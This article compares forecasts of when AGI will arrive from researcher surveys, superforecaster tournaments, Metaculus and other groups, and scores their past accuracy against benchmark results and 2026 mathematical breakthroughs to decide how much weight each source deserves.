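Some of this reflects different beliefs about AI. XPT teams had to write out their reasoning, and in Hadshar's summary both sides discussed scaling laws, the patterns in which models improve predictably as developers use more computing power and data. Forecasters arguing for early dates thought these patterns might continue, while those arguing for later dates thought they might break down, in which case AGI would need new breakthroughs whose timing nobody knows how to predict.

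The early side also pointed out that people who spend a lot of time thinking about AGI timelines tend to expect it sooner. That could be because they find the evidence persuasive, or because people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to study it. Both explanations are also possible for Metaculus and Samotsvety, and none of these surveys can settle which is right.

Respondents also disagree about how soon AI will be able to do AI research, which matters because AI that improves itself could speed up everything else. 80,000 Hours reports that the median researcher in the 2023 ESPAI gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. This was a question about an occupation, and such questions tend to get late answers. Even so, the difference from the AI Digest participants is large, since half of them expected AI to do every cognitive task, including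 AI research, by 2030.

People can also agree about which benchmark results to expect over the next few years and disagree about what those results mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree crucially about how much progress on benchmarks indicates progress towards AGI. Benchmark tasks tend to be tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs going on at once.

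The spring 2026 answers to LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, fit this explanation well. The median superforecaster expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. But the same superforecasters didn't expect AGI, meaning AI that can also do nearly all other desk work at a professional level, until 2047.

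## Checking past accuracy and deciding how much weight each source has earned

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives. But all of these groups have also forecast smaller steps in AI, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. Most of the ones about what AI can do were too cautious, in one case by almost three decades.

### The researchers' record

In the 2016 ESPAI, AI Impacts also asked researchers about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing Python code. Levermore (2023) checked which of them AI could do by February 2023 and gave the researchers' median answers a Brier score. This score is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

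The researchers scored 0.21. They had expected AI to manage about nine of the tasks by then, and Levermore judged that it had managed ten. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it to happen 1.5 times as fast. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander jokes that only the 352 experts who answered this survey saw the AI revolution coming.

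That is a bit generous to the researchers, because someone who knew only that AI would manage 10 of the 32 tasks, and who gave every task a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. The researchers were right about the overall pace but much less accurate about which tasks would come first. They gave eight tasks at least an even chance, and AI had done all but laundry and three video-game tasks. AI also did six tasks that they had thought less likely than not, five of which involved language or code.

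Levermore warns that some of the judgements were subjective and that the method rounds probabilities down. A researcher who gave a task a 10% chance of being done within five years and a 50% chance within ten counts as having said 10%, which makes the group look more cautious than it was.

Researchers continued to underestimate AI's progress in language and code. 80,000 Hours points out that in 2022 they still thought AI wouldn't write simple Python until around 2027. Levermore counted that task as done by February 2023, and 80,000 Hours, more cautiously, says AI could definitely do it by 2024.

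ESPAI respondents did far worse on mathematics. In December 2024, their median date for AI solving a major open problem was about 2054. Just 21 months later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 AI agents were involved. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Yates (2026) in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the organisation behind Lean and the Mathlib Initiative confirmed the proof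 a day after the announcement.

If respondents with a 50% date of 2054 thought the chance was the same every year, they would have given about a 4% chance to a solution by September 2026. Events with a 4% chance do happen, so this miss would be forgivable on its own. But the 2016 respondents were even further off, with a median date of 2066 for AI both coming up with top theorems and proving them.

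HLMI includes mathematics, so the 2026 proofs remove one good reason researchers had for putting it decades away. That doesn't mean HLMI is 28 years closer than they thought, because some other task could still delay it. Robotics may be one such task, since Levermore found that it had progressed more slowly than researchers expected in their 2016 answers.

LEAP's experts did better on the same subject. In 2025 their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They disagreed a lot, though. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them put the chance at around 81% and another quarter at 30%.

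### Experts and superforecasters since 2022

XPT, the 2022 tournament, included 38 short-range questions that had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate over all subjects. Both groups' forecasts for AI were too low. Language models scored much higher than either group had forecast on three sets of test questions, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the specialists did, so their skill at forecasting politics evidently didn't transfer to AI.

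The same thing has happened with LEAP, even though its panelists started answering in 2025, when they had seen several years of fast progress.

| Measure | When experts answered | Median expert forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2025 | 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard section (programming) | November to December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
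| METR 80% time horizon | April to May 2026 | 3.4 hours at end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |

AI passed the FrontierMath level experts expected for 2030 more than three years early. The forecasts come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and the outcome from Todd.

The programming forecast, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, looks worse, since models reached the score forecast for 2030 within weeks. But as a reader points out in a comment below the article, the test had only 15 problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five where the previous leaders had solved one each. Each problem solved adds almost seven percentage points to the score. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%.

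METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. The record was an hour and a half on 20 April 2026, when LEAP asked its panel what it would be by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours and the median member of the public expected 3. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model passed the public's figure before the survey closed. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October he thought this was on track. If he is right, experts and superforecasters will have been too low by nearly half when forecasting eight months ahead.

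From results like these, Todd ranks the groups' accuracy over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders mostly predicted advances slightly too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that things leaders said would take six months took six to eighteen months. Events moved 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme when it came out.

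Todd's ranking is probably right overall, but the gap between experts and superforecasters is small and may be closing. In spring 2026, superforecasters gave slightly higher forecasts than experts on METR's measure. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

These misses aren't independent, either. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd's own forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who forecast that way would have underestimated progress in mathematics, programming and task length because of a single mistake. Todd also admits to wrongly expecting benchmark scores to rise by a steady number of points. When progress is exponential, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as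 going from 10% to 20%.

### Metaculus and AI Digest

Metaculus (2023) scored its own AI forecasts in May 2023. On 64 yes/no questions, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207. On 88 questions that asked for a number or a date, it scored 0.096 on a similar scale, clearly better than the 0.172 it would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over the whole range. The second result is more relevant to an AGI date.

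Critics had called the yes/no result close to chance. Metaculus replies that even a perfect forecaster gets a poor Brier score on questions that really are toss-ups. In its simulation, a community whose probabilities were exactly right would still have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

The bigger problem is that many of the questions were about funding, laws or company strategy, and Metaculus itself cautions that a good overall record doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question. Each score is also an average over the life of the question, so it includes forecasts from the final days, when the answer may have been almost obvious. An earlier check, *An examination of Metaculus’ resolved AI predictions*, found that forecasters had been too confident, with surprises in both directions.

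The AGI questions also show surprises in both directions. The median for general AI has moved about four decades earlier since 2020, so the early forecasters were far too late if the recent ones are anywhere near right. But in July 2023 the community's median for weakly general AI was January 2026, and in mid-2026 the question was still open, with a median in 2027. An event should happen after its median date half the time, so this is weak evidence of a mistake. Still, it suggests that Metaculus forecasters moved the date earlier too quickly in the year before July 2023.

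Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest participants, another group with early AGI dates, made forecasts for the end of that year. Epoch AI compared the forecasts with what happened.

| Measure at end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
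| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents' benchmark forecasts were about right, except that they were too low on Cybench and somewhat low on OSWorld. Their revenue forecasts were the least accurate. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which was still too low.

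This record is much better than that of LEAP's experts, but Epoch AI's data doesn't suggest that people who expect AGI early are better judges of AI. Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later, and if anything were slightly less accurate. So accuracy over one year doesn't show whose AGI date is right, at least within this group.

### Whether short-run skill carries over to AGI

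The usual argument for the researcher surveys is that researchers understand the technology, including which methods have stalled and which problems are harder than they look from outside. But 80,000 Hours argues that publishing papers on one type of algorithm is poor preparation for judging trends across the whole field. In their report on the 2023 ESPAI, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart concede that their respondents are experts in AI but have no particular skill at forecasting.

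Metaculus users and superforecasters practise forecasting, learn from their scores, and can change their forecasts as soon as news arrives. But nearly all of that practice is on questions that close within months or a few years. Levermore looked for evidence on whether good short-term forecasters are also good at long-term forecasting, and found none either way.

Better evidence suggests that general forecasting skill carries over poorly to AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work almost everywhere else fail. Automated forecasting systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. Yet in the summer of 2026, top forecasters, both human and automated, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in September. This was a worse miss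 than the ESPAI respondents' forecast of 2054, because the forecasters had seen another year and a half of progress and were looking only a few months ahead.

If people already use all the evidence they have, the probability they give to AGI by 2035, say, should not drift predictably up or down. When it keeps rising, they are probably reacting too little to each piece of news, and we should expect AGI sooner than they do. Researchers' forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and LEAP's panelists have also raised their estimates of AI's impact.

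For the researchers, that argument is fairly convincing. For Metaculus, it stopped holding in early 2025. The median date for general AI was April 2030 in February 2025, slipped to 2033, and was back to April 2030 by November 2026. Anyone who had extrapolated the earlier trend would have expected a date well before 2030 by now. It is odd that the median ended up where it started after 21 months in which AI beat almost everyone's expectations. Perhaps Metaculus forecasters had already expected progress this fast, or perhaps the remaining obstacles are ones we learn little about from the news, such as the model car.

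### The weights other people have chosen

In a 2023 review of forecasts of transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did), Epoch AI had eight of its staff say how much they trusted each source. They divided their trust among five forecasts based on judgement:

| Forecast | Median date | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety forecasters | 2043 | 0.40 |
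| Metaculus (October 2022) | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Ajeya Cotra, AI researcher | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky, writer on AI risk | 2060 | 0.12 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 2059 | 0.08 |

Metaculus got almost three times the weight of the survey, and none of the eight trusted the survey more. The combined median was 2045.

Epoch AI's staff divided a separate set of weights among mathematical models, which estimate a date from things like computing power or economic history. They gave 0.5 to Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates how much computing AI will need by comparing it with brains and evolution, and 0.28 to a model based on how long AI research has already gone without success. Together the models gave a median of 2089. Because each set of weights adds up to 1, the weights don't show whether staff trusted models more than surveys.

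Epoch AI says most of its staff knew Metaculus and Samotsvety well and trusted their forecasting ability. Staff disagreed more about the survey, partly because researchers choose whether to answer it. That objection is weak because Metaculus forecasters also choose to take part. Staff may have favored Metaculus and Samotsvety partly because they were familiar with them, and Epoch AI says not to take the numbers too literally.

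80,000 Hours is more sceptical and finds none of the groups especially reliable, but it puts some weight on all of them. It concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, though many experts doubt it. It prefers to estimate a date from the causes of AI progress, such as computing power and better algorithms, rather than by choosing which group to believe.

It's reasonable to use both sources, but they don't need equal weight. For AI that does desk work, the three-to-one ratio in favour of Metaculus still looks roughly right. The researchers' 2047 figure is three years old, and their forecasts have since proved decades too late for what many people thought was the hardest mental work. The case for favouring Metaculus is weaker for milestones that need robots. Researchers in 2016 gave AI an even chance of folding laundry by about 2022, and it missed that date, so their errors on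 physical work don't suggest that HLMI will arrive earlier than they expect. Metaculus forecasters also haven't shown that they are any better at predicting progress in robotics.
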